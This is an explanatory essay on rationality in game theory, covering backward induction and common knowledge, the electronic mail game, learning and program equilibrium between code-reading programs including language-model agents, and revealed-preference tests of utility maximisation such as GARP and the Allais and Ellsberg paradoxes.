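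The conclusion about the third move requires only that Ann is rational. The conclusion about the second requires that Bob is rational and knows that Ann is. The conclusion about the first requires that Ann is rational, and that she knows both that Bob is rational and that he knows she is. A longer centipede requires more levels of knowledge, so the argument becomes less secure as the game gets longer and the players have more to gain from passing.

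### What should Bob think if Ann passes?

The argument so far needs only a few levels of knowledge, but adding more creates a problem. Suppose Bob also knows that Ann knows everything she used in her reasoning. He can then work out that she will take at the first move. If she passes, something he thought he knew must be false, and he has to decide which belief to give up.

Perhaps Ann passed by accident, in which case she will probably take at her next move and Bob should take now. Or perhaps she is irrational and will pass again. Bob gets 4 if he takes. If he passes, he gets 6 if Ann passes again and 3 if she takes, so he should pass if he thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that she will pass again.

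Ann can anticipate this. If she passes and Bob then passes, she can take 4 at the third move. If he takes, she gets 1. Since taking at once gives her 2, she should pass if she thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that Bob will pass too. A perfectly rational Ann might therefore pass to make Bob think she is irrational. But if Bob suspects this, her pass is no longer much evidence that she is irrational, and he should take.

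Cristina Bicchieri, in *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (1988), and Philip Reny concluded that common knowledge of rationality breaks down at Bob's move. Reny argued that it can hold throughout a game only in trivial cases, where backward induction leads the players through every decision point. Ken Binmore had already questioned backward induction in 1987. His *Rationality and Backward Induction* maintains that rational players wouldn't necessarily return to their backward-induction strategies after someone had departed from them.

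Robert Stalnaker argued that players can have common knowledge of rationality and still not follow backward induction. This is easiest to see when their interests are the same. In one such game, the order of moves is the same as before, but both players get 2 if Ann stops at the first move, 1 if Bob stops at the second, 0 if Ann stops at the third and 3 if nobody stops. By backward induction, nobody should stop. Ann would carry on at the third move, so Bob should carry on at the second, and so should Ann at the first.

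But suppose Bob expects Ann to stop at the first move and would think her erratic if she didn't. If he then thought it more than 2/3 likely that she would stop at the third move, he would stop at the second to be sure of getting 1. Ann knows this, so she stops at the first move and gets 2. Her choice is rational given what she knows about Bob, and stopping would be rational for him given what he would believe if she continued. All of this can be common knowledge, and they still miss the outcome that is best for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a game with this structure that Joseph Halpern designed to illustrate Stalnaker's result.

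Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality does lead to the backward-induction outcome in games where everyone sees all the earlier moves. His definition of rationality covers every decision a player might face, including those the player knows will never come up, and judges each by what the player knows at the start. In the common-interest game, Bob knows at the start that Ann would carry on at the third move, so he would be irrational to stop at the second. Stalnaker instead judges that decision by what Bob would believe once Ann had surprised him.

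Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, shows that both results are correct but rest on different interpretations of the phrase "if the player were to reach this point". Binmore (2011), in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem*, similarly argues that Aumann's claim can be justified if we reinterpret "knowledge".

The remaining question is which interpretation suits a real game. Dekel and Gul say that the formal defences of backward induction have an "ignore the past" feature, since a player's earlier departures don't change what others expect of her later. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction*, make this explicit by showing that each player has to know that the players will be rational at later decisions, but not that they were rational at earlier ones. Ignoring the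 past is sensible if departures are accidental, but it would be strange in a centipede game of a hundred moves after Ann had already passed thirty times.

Aumann later found an argument for the centipede game that avoids the question of how Bob would react to a surprise. Suppose it is common knowledge at the start that both players will choose rationally whenever they actually have to move. If play reached Ann's second move, she would take. Bob would know that, so by passing he would have knowingly accepted 3 instead of 4. That would be irrational, so play can't reach Ann's second move. If play reached Bob's move, then, it would have to end there, and Ann would have knowingly accepted 1 instead of 2 by passing. That would also be irrational, so she must take at the first move.

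This seems right to me, but Bob can't use it if Ann does pass, because her pass shows that the assumption was false. It also depends on the players having knowledge and not merely belief. Suppose Bob starts out certain that Ann will take at once. He plans to pass if she doesn't, because he would then think her irrational and likely to pass again. Ann correctly guesses his plan, passes, and takes 4 at the third move. Both players are rational, and this can be common belief at the start, even though Bob is wrong about what Ann will do. Elchanan Ben-Porath worked out which strategies are compatible with this kind of common belief, and Dekel and Gul consider common belief at the start the most natural assumption for games with successive moves.

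### The electronic mail game

Common knowledge of rationality can also give implausible results when nobody makes a surprising move. The best-known example is Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989). *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) analyses a version in which Ann and Bob each choose A or B. Playing A always gives 0. A fair coin decides whether conditions are good or bad. In good conditions, each player gets 1 if both play B, but a player who plays B alone loses 2. In bad conditions, anyone who plays B loses 2.

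Only Ann learns how the coin landed. If conditions are good, her computer sends Bob's a message, and the two computers automatically reply to each other until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1/10 chance of getting lost. When the exchange ends, each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

If Ann's computer has sent nothing, she knows that conditions are bad and plays A. If Bob's has sent nothing, either conditions are bad (probability 10/11) or the first message got lost (probability 1/11). He knows that Ann plays A in the first case. Even if she were certain to play B in the second, his expected payoff from B would be −2 × 10/11 + 1 × 1/11 = −19/11, so he plays A.

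Now suppose Ann's computer has sent one message. Either that message got lost, with probability 10/19, or it arrived and Bob's reply got lost, with probability 9/19. She knows that Bob plays A in the first case, so her expected payoff from B is at most −2 × 10/19 + 1 × 9/19 = −11/19, and she plays A. Bob reasons the same way if his computer has sent one message, and so does Ann if hers has sent two. At every stage, a player thinks it slightly more likely than not that their own last message got lost, and knows that the other plays A in that case. So if rationality is common knowledge, neither player ever plays B, however many messages get through.

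Rubinstein thought this result was very counterintuitive. If Ann and Bob have each sent ten messages, both know that conditions are good, both know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. It's hard to believe that they would be irrational to play B, and Lederman cites several experiments on similar games in which people often do so after only a few messages.

Many levels of knowledge can have quite different effects from common knowledge. Dekel and Gul discuss a better approximation to common knowledge, due to Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, in which everyone thinks an event is, say, at least 99% likely, everyone thinks it at least 99% likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. If players have this kind of near-certainty about the payoffs and each other's rationality, and the percentage is high enough, they will still use only strategies that survive repeated elimination.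 The messages never produce such near-certainty about whether conditions are good, because there is always a level at which someone has serious doubts.

Many writers have concluded that people need common knowledge to coordinate. Lederman argues instead that people can coordinate rationally after a few messages, so we should reject one of the assumptions that imply they can't. He focuses on common knowledge of rationality, though he allows that another assumption about what is common knowledge might be the one to reject.

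To show that this is enough, Lederman describes a model with two types of Ann. A reckless Ann plays B once her computer has sent one message, although her expected payoff is −11/19. A sensible Ann waits until it has sent two. Suppose Bob's computer has sent one message, and he thinks there is a 60% chance that Ann is reckless. A reckless Ann will play B, so he gets 1 against her if he plays B too. A sensible Ann will play B only if his reply arrived, so he expects −11/19 against her. His expected payoff from B is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−11/19) = 7/19, and he plays it. A sensible Ann who has sent two messages has a good reason to play B as well, because Bob may well be thinking this way. Lederman explains how to extend the model so that the players are certain of each other's rationality for any finite number of levels and still play B.

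The doubt can be many levels up, but it has to be quite large. In the two-type model, Bob plays B after one message only if he thinks the chance that Ann is reckless is more than 11/30, or about 37%. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson offered a different way out. If the computers can send only a limited number of messages, then in some equilibria the players choose B after enough messages have arrived. This suggests that the paradox depends partly on the endless automatic replies, which ordinary conversations don't have.

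Lederman also has a more general argument that doesn't depend on this game. Standard decision theory describes how people should act given their beliefs, but mostly leaves open what those beliefs should be. For example, it doesn't require anyone to be certain of the laws of physics. Whether another person is rational is also a question of fact that logic alone can't settle, so a rational player can doubt that others are rational, or that they believe she is. Lederman compares common knowledge of rationality to the assumption in physics that objects are single points. The physics assumption makes the mathematics easier and often gives the right answer, but taking it literally leads to false conclusions, such as that bridges have no length.

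## Can a program reason perfectly about other programs?

Programs can read each other's source code, which gives them information about their opponents that people lack, but they still can't always predict each other's choices. When two programs each try to predict the other before choosing, they may never finish, and in some games they can't both succeed however long they take. Much of the theory of rational play between programs is an attempt to avoid this problem.

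### Two programs predicting each other

Suppose Ann and Bob each send a program to play matching pennies, where Ann wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ. Each program has the other's source code and unlimited computing time. Ann's program could run Bob's to predict which side it will show, then show the same side. But if Bob's program also starts by running Ann's, which runs Bob's, and so on forever, neither program ever shows a coin.

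A better method of prediction wouldn't help. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that a program that uses no random numbers will definitely show either heads or tails. Suppose Ann's program shows heads. If Bob's predicts this, it shows tails. But if Ann's predicts that, it shows tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it shows heads. Assuming that Ann's program shows tails leads to the same contradiction.

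Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, put the argument in terms of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited time and memory. The players begin by exchanging their Gödel numbers, which encode the full text of their programs. A universal Turing machine, which can run any other program, could predict its opponent if it were only watching, but it can't do so perfectly while also playing the game. Binmore concluded that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal.

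More computing power doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the programs could consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program will ever stop. They could then predict ordinary programs, but not every program that consults the oracle.

The contradiction depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to every belief about what the other player will do, so a program can predict that a rational opponent will defect without having to run the opponent's code. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in fixed actions, so two programs that choose fixed actions cannot both predict each other correctly and respond optimally.

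Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, show that in repeated games, some strategies that a Turing machine can play have no best response that a Turing machine can play. A program facing such a strategy can't maximise its expected utility even if it knows exactly what its opponent will do in every situation.

### Learning to predict

A program that can't deduce its opponent's strategy might still learn it from experience. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat the same game infinitely many times. Each player starts with a belief about the others' strategies, updates it on the evidence by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to it. If each initial belief contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using,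 the players come to predict each other accurately and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Each player must know its own payoffs, but doesn't need to know the others' payoffs or believe that the others are rational.

Ann can learn Bob's strategy even while he is learning hers, because her belief is about the rule by which he reacts to history. His actions change as he learns, but that rule stays the same.

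Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player expects the other to cooperate until some round (which may never come) or until somebody defects, and to defect from then on. If Ann is sure that Bob will start defecting in round 10, her best response is to start in round 9, provided she cares enough about later rounds. Bob has already given her strategy some probability, because it is of the same kind. In the end they either cooperate forever or defect forever.

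But the example no longer works if the players also consider tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. After Ann has defected and Bob has retaliated, she may benefit from cooperating once to see whether he forgives her. No strategy on the list does that, so Bob may have ruled out her best response.

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough in a certain sense, each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, give an example using a version of matching pennies. Each player thinks the other is tossing a coin of unknown bias and estimates the bias from past rounds. A player is indifferent between heads and tails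 only at one exact estimate, which almost never comes up. So each player shows heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others, a strategy the other had ruled out by assuming a coin toss.

Foster and Young's theorem allows any beliefs and any method of learning from observed actions, but assumes that players are unsure of each other's payoffs. In their example, the players win treats instead of money. In a slightly simplified version, Bob wins a Coke, worth 1 to him, if he shows tails against heads, and a bag of chips, worth *v*, if he shows heads against tails. Only Bob knows *v*.

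If Ann were certain to show tails and Bob predicted this, he would be certain to show heads, and if Ann predicted that, she would switch. So if both predict well, at least one of them must be randomising. Suppose Bob is, and he expects Ann to show heads with probability p. Tails is then worth p to him and heads is worth (1 − p)*v*. He is willing to randomise only if these are exactly equal, which requires *v* = p/(1 − p). For example, if the first ten rounds have led him to expect heads with probability 0.127, *v* must be 0.127/0.873, or about 0.145. But his taste for chips, and therefore *v*, was fixed before the game began. Only finitely many histories could have led up to round 11, so only finitely many values of *v* could make him willing to randomise. If *v* could have been any number in some interval, the probability that it has one of those values is zero. The same argument applies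 to Ann, so in every round at least one of them is predicting badly.

In this version, the players care only about the current round. Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who plan ahead. If the payoffs in a game like matching pennies vary slightly at random, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other's behavior, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium.

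The theorem is about the players' predictions, and an outside observer may predict better. If both players use fictitious play in matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium mixture, so an economist could use the equilibrium to describe their average behaviour even though neither player is following it. The theorem also requires strict maximisation. A program allowed to fall slightly short of the maximum payoff could toss a coin whenever its two options were nearly equal.

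In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) found a partial way around Nachbar's result. Convergence to equilibrium requires only that players can learn optimal play, not every strategy someone might use. Players' beliefs can meet this weaker requirement in many games, including coordination games such as the one between the two cafés.

### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

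Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction in matching pennies by using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether another program will output 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

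The last condition matters for a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is then allowed to answer at random.

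A program can use the oracle to find a best response. Suppose its two actions have expected utilities u(0) and u(1), on a scale from 0 to 1. The program queries the oracle about whether a second program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The second program outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, which is more than 1/2 if action 1 is better, less than 1/2 if action 0 is better, and exactly 1/2 if they are equally good. So the first program takes action 1 if the oracle answers yes and action 0 if it answers no. In matching pennies, the oracle's answers are consistent for both players only if each player shows heads half the time.

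Programs of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle with which they play it. In the café game, both programs go to the first café under one oracle and to the second under another. They meet because they use the same oracle, not because they deduce where to go.

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to find a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. The set contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can play, including all those an ordinary program can play. If Ann gives some probability to each of these strategies, her best response is also in the set, so an opponent who does the same has given it some probability too. Leike and colleagues also proved that an ordinary program can approximate a reflective oracle as closely as we like, although it can't compute how close it has come.

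Learning can still fail if the players don't know the rules of the game. In one example, Ann repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails in matching pennies, while Bob always shows heads. Ann wins two thirds of the rounds. She could win all of them by always showing heads, and Bob could win all of them by showing the opposite of her sequence. But each is almost certain from the start that changing routine would mean getting nothing ever again, so neither changes.

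Leike and colleagues solve this with Thompson sampling. The player picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as though it were true, and then picks again. Players who use this method eventually play almost optimally against each other in any game that a program can run. They do so by taking risks that an expected-utility maximiser with the same beliefs would sometimes refuse.

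*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, where the players know the game and maximise expected utility. It supplies the missing construction and proves that these players converge to approximate equilibrium.

The new result is consistent with the impossibility results. Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every randomising strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the first was reasonably likely to take. The new set doesn't satisfy that condition. Foster and Young's theorem relies on payoffs that could be any real number in an interval, so exact indifference has probability zero. The new result covers only payoffs that a program can compute, and the oracle can shift the players'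 beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

All the players must still share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might fit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. There is no obvious reason to expect programs from companies that don't cooperate to share an oracle.

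### A guarantee for language-model agents?

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) applies this line of work to language models. Kang argues that these models behave more like samplers than maximisers because their outputs are partly random. The paper therefore studies agents that randomly draw one strategy for the opponent, with probabilities given by their current beliefs, and then play a best response to it.

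If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the expected loss from guessing, compared with a best response to the agent's whole belief, is at most the probability that two independent guesses would differ. For example, an agent that gives one strategy a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 loses at most 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18 on average. The loss approaches zero as the agent becomes certain.

Kang proves that such agents, with no special training, eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. The proof makes the strong assumption that each agent has a finite list of strategies the opponent might be using, and that the list includes the true one. It also assumes that the agent becomes nearly certain over time that the opponent is using either the true strategy or one that poses the same decision problem from then on. The theorem excludes a class of games, including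 matching pennies, in which any player who had to announce a fixed action in advance would be at a disadvantage.

Kang assumes that the opponent's true strategy is on the list, which is the grain-of-truth assumption again. In the simulations, a language model picked the opponent's strategy from a short list designed to meet the assumptions, and the agent then tested possible replies to see which did best. The guarantee therefore applies to a procedure built around a language model, and may not hold if someone simply describes a game to the model and asks for a move.

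Kang also considers agents that predict only the opponent's next move and respond to it. Under similar assumptions, they eventually reach an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection, even if both players care enough about the future that the threat of ending cooperation could sustain it.

### When one choice is evidence about another

Everything so far treats an opponent's action as something to predict and then respond to. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker compares other agents' acts to chance events and natural disasters, "just facts about an uncertain world". Eliminating strictly dominated strategies relies on this view, since in the Prisoner's Dilemma the view implies that Bob is equally likely to cooperate whatever Ann does.

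That is doubtful if Bob is a copy of Ann. Let q be the probability that he cooperates if she does, and r the probability that he cooperates if she defects. With the same payoffs as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0), Ann can expect 3q from cooperating and 4r + (1 − r) = 3r + 1 from defecting. She does better by cooperating if q exceeds r by more than 1/3. For two identical programs with identical inputs and no randomness, q is 1 and r is 0, so Ann gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

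Philosophers disagree about whether Ann should calculate this way. Evidential decision theorists say she should, because her choice is good evidence of her copy's. Causal decision theorists say she should consider only what her choice would cause. Her choice doesn't affect the copy's, so she gets 1 more by defecting whatever the copy does. Fallenstein and colleagues' programs reason causally, so two copies of one would both defect. An evidential theorist can object that causal reasoners who meet their copies predictably get 1 each when they could have had 3. A causal theorist can reply that those who got 3 had opponents who cooperated, and would have got 4 by defecting.

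An engineer who builds a program to play against copies of itself doesn't need to know which theory is right about the choice each copy faces. Her design causes what both copies do, so she should make them cooperate with each other.

But the copies have to be very similar in the relevant way. Language models usually pick words partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt may act differently. If their random draws are independent, one copy's action adds little to what the shared prompt and model already reveal about the other's. Whether models play differently when they believe they face similar models is an empirical question.

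### Programs that read each other's code

If programs can read each other, they can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even if their owners reason causally. Binmore once suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads, and Moshe Tennenholtz developed a theory of such players in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program, which receives the text of both programs and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

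Suppose Ann and Bob both submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, so each player gets 3. If Ann submitted anything else, Bob's program would defect and she would get at most 1, so this is an equilibrium. Ann and Bob still choose independently and maximise expected utility. But Bob's action now depends on which program Ann submits, so a program that always defects no longer dominates the others.

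This equilibrium is fragile, because an extra space in either program would make both defect. Two engineers who wanted to cooperate but worked separately would almost certainly write different source code.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that responds to what its opponent does rather than to how the opponent's code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If the proof system is sound, an opponent that always defects can't exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that such an opponent will cooperate.

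Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true," it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both would cooperate. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates. Andrew Critch later proved a version for programs that search only through proofs up to a certain length.

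FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which gives it 3 when it could have had 4 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) presents a program that uses simulation instead of proofs. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates without simulating. Each earlier program in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. With ε = 0.05,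 the chain contains 20 programs on average.

The drawback is that the program occasionally cooperates with a defector. At ε = 0.05, an opponent that always defects gets an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, but it would get 3 by cooperating, so it has no incentive to exploit this.

Even perfect access to code doesn't guarantee cooperation. If Bob submits a program that always defects, Ann can't get more than 1, so two such programs are also an equilibrium. Other equilibria are unfair. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates when it plays for Ann, defects half the time when it plays for Bob, and always defects if the two players' texts differ. Ann then gets 1.5 on average and Bob gets 3.5. Ann would get at most 1 by submitting something else, so she has no reason to change. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs that independent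 mixed strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them to. Players who aim at different cooperative equilibria may also end up defecting against each other, as FairBot and the program that checks for identical text would.

The code on display must also be the code that runs. If Ann could show Bob a copy of FairBot and secretly run a program that always defects, she would get 4. If Bob suspected this, he would ignore whatever she showed him. This condition is especially hard to meet with language models, because a model's choice depends on its prompt as well as its weights (the numbers set by training), and a company may keep both secret. Even with full access, an opponent would have little hope of proving how a large network will choose, so simulating it is more realistic. The condition is probably easiest to meet when both programs run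 on the same operator's machines, because the operator can check what each is running and vouch for it to the other.

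## Do people choose as if they maximised a utility function?

The last two sections assumed that players maximise expected utility. Economists can test whether real people choose as if they maximised a utility function without knowing what those people want. They use a revealed-preference test, which checks each person's choices for contradictions. Most people come fairly close to passing. They do less well if the function has to take the expected-utility form, and in bargaining many clearly care about more than their own money.

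### Catching a contradiction

Suppose Ann spends $10 a day on apples and bananas. On Monday apples cost $1 and bananas cost $2, and on Tuesday the prices are reversed.

| | 2 apples and 4 bananas | 4 apples and 2 bananas |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost on Monday** | $10 (Ann buys this) | $8 |
| **Cost on Tuesday** | $8 | $10 (Ann buys this) |

On Monday she could have bought the second basket and $2 worth of extra fruit. If she prefers more fruit to less, she must prefer the first basket to the second. By the same reasoning, her purchase on Tuesday shows that she prefers the second to the first. Her tastes might have changed overnight, so experimenters usually collect all of a person's choices in one sitting.

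Contradictions can also involve longer chains of choices. A basket is directly revealed preferred to another if the person bought it when the other cost no more. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) covers chains of such comparisons. If a chain leads from basket X to basket Z, X must have cost at least as much as Z when the person bought Z. Otherwise, they paid more than they needed to for something no better.

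Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices from budgets like these satisfies GARP if and only if some increasing utility function exists that all the choices maximise. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, state the theorem with a set of inequalities that help to explain it. Give each basket *i* a utility Uᵢ, and let λᵢ be the value of an extra dollar on the day the person bought it, which must be positive. The choices satisfy GARP exactly when we can find numbers such that, for every pair of baskets,

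Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ × (cost of *i* − cost of *j*, both at the prices when the person bought *j*)

So basket *i* can be better than basket *j* only if it would have cost more that day. For Ann, the inequalities are U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible.

Most people who make dozens of choices violate GARP at least once, so researchers also measure how severe the violations are. Suppose we count Ann as passing up a cheaper basket only if it cost less than some fraction *e* of what she spent. If *e* is 0.9, the contradiction remains, because $8 is less than $9. If *e* is 0.8, it disappears. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index is the largest fraction at which no contradictions remain, so Ann's index is 0.8. Roughly, she may be wasting up to a fifth of her budget. An index of 1 means that her choices are consistent, or that an arbitrarily small change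 would make them so. Some researchers treat anything above 0.95 as close enough to consistent, but that threshold is only a convention.

### How consistent are people?

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran this test on 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times, with a new budget and new prices each time. At the end, the computer randomly picked one round and one of the two accounts, and the person received 25 euro cents for every point in that account.

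The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's contradictions. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier experiment, even though their 50 budgets gave them more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, people with more education or higher incomes scored higher, as did younger people and men. The largest gap, between young and old, was only about five percentage points.

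Choi and colleagues also compared the scores with household wealth. Households whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. Adding earlier years' income barely changed the result. Choi and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. That seems plausible, though the main estimate rests on only 517 households, and managing more money might give people practice at this kind of choice.

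Consistent choices can still be bad ones. Someone who puts every point in the first account gets a perfect index of 1, even though the second account is often cheaper and equally likely to pay. Choi and colleagues checked for such mistakes by adding a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts swapped, and recalculating the index. The index stays the same for someone who treats the two accounts alike, but the average index fell to 0.733.

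### The Allais paradox and noisy choices

Expected utility theory requires people to weight utilities by probabilities, but GARP doesn't. The earlier Allais example tested this requirement with two choices. The first was between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and the second was between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 experiment with the same numbers, 80% of people chose the certain payment in the first problem, but 65% chose the larger prize in the second. So at least 45% made both choices, which an expected-utility maximiser would do only if they were indifferent or made a mistake. Economists call this the common-ratio effect.

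Maurice Allais also described another pattern, the common-consequence effect. Suppose you can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. But if the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, many of the same people prefer the second. With the utility of nothing set at 0, the first choice implies that

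u(1m) > 0.10 × u(5m) + 0.89 × u(1m)

and therefore that 0.11 × u(1m) > 0.10 × u(5m). The second choice implies the opposite.

People also make mistakes, and these can look like a common-ratio effect. Suppose the certain $3,000 is worth 4 units of utility more to Ann than the 80% chance of $4,000. Dividing the probabilities by four reduces the difference to 1 unit. If she misjudges each difference by a random amount, equally likely to be anything between −5 and 5 units, she chooses the $3,000 option 90% of the time in the first problem and only 60% of the time in the second. An experimenter who compared these percentages might wrongly conclude that her preferences violate expected utility.

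Christina McGranaghan and colleagues used this objection in 2024 to challenge decades of evidence. When they asked people to put a money value on the gambles instead, they found no systematic common-ratio effect.

*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) defends the older evidence. Errors like Ann's move her probability of choosing an option towards 50%, but never past it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore look for studies where the majority switches from the safer option in the first problem to the riskier one in the second. In a survey of 143 studies, 79% found that fewer people chose the safer option in the second problem, which noise could explain. In 41% the majority switched in the direction Allais predicted, and in 7% it switched in the opposite direction. They also show that money valuations can be misleading.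 For a risk-averse person, overestimating a gamble's utility raises its money value by more than an equal underestimate lowers it, so errors don't average out.

Noise can still make a majority switch if people differ enough. Suppose two thirds of people always choose the safer option in the first problem, but are so nearly indifferent in the second that they choose each option half the time. The other third always gamble. The share choosing the safer option then falls from 2/3 to 1/3, although everyone's underlying preferences fit expected utility. If we allow for this possibility, most of the published studies don't refute the theory.

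Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that such a lenient test almost never detects a real violation. They simulated choices by people who distort probabilities, as in Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. The lenient test detected the violation in 3 of 10,000 simulations, while the majority test detected it in 9,727. Kahneman and Tversky's result narrowly fails even the lenient test, because the share choosing the safer option fell from 80% to 35%, and this kind of noise can't reduce that share by more than half.

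The majority test gives a much lower figure for McGranaghan and colleagues' own experiments, where 10% show the common-ratio effect and 10% show the reverse, partly because they used a wider range of prizes and probabilities. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who distorts probabilities and tried 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383 produced the effect, and in all of them the certain payment was within 20% of the gamble's average payout. So expected utility may predict most choices between randomly selected gambles quite well, and fail mainly where the options are close in value.

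### The Ellsberg paradox

In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paradox, unlike in the Allais problems, people don't know all the probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they maximise expected utility, the first choice implies that they think black has a probability below 1/3. The second implies that they think the same of yellow, because "black or yellow" has a probability of 2/3, while "red or yellow" has a probability of 1/3 plus that of yellow. These beliefs are inconsistent, because the probabilities of black and yellow must add up to 2/3.

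Someone can choose this way and still satisfy GARP. Suppose Ann buys tickets that each pay $1 if a particular colour comes up. Black tickets cost 1 token, red 2 and yellow 3, and she spends 17 tokens on 4 black, 5 red and 1 yellow. She buys more red than black even though red costs twice as much, so if she has a single set of probabilities, she must think red more likely than black. When the prices of black and yellow are swapped, she swaps her holdings of them too, which implies that she thinks red more likely than yellow. Those beliefs are impossible, but her choices don't violate GARP, because each set of tickets would have cost 23 tokens at the other set's prices, which was more than she had. She could be maximising a utility function that gives extra weight to whichever unknown colour would pay her less.

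*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices of this kind. It compared the results with those of 168 people who did the same task but knew that all three probabilities were 1/3. Not knowing the odds made no detectable difference to how well people's choices fitted either GARP or expected utility.

People's choices in both groups fitted expected utility only loosely. Among people who didn't know the odds, 29% scored above 0.9 on a version of the efficiency index that requires expected utility with equal probabilities. When the utility function was allowed to treat the unknown odds differently from choice to choice, 68% scored above 0.9. A model that gives extra weight to the better or worse of the two uncertain payoffs fitted 43% of people better than any utility function that treats all three outcomes alike, while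 a utility function of that kind was the better fit for 45%. On average, people were only mildly averse to unknown odds.

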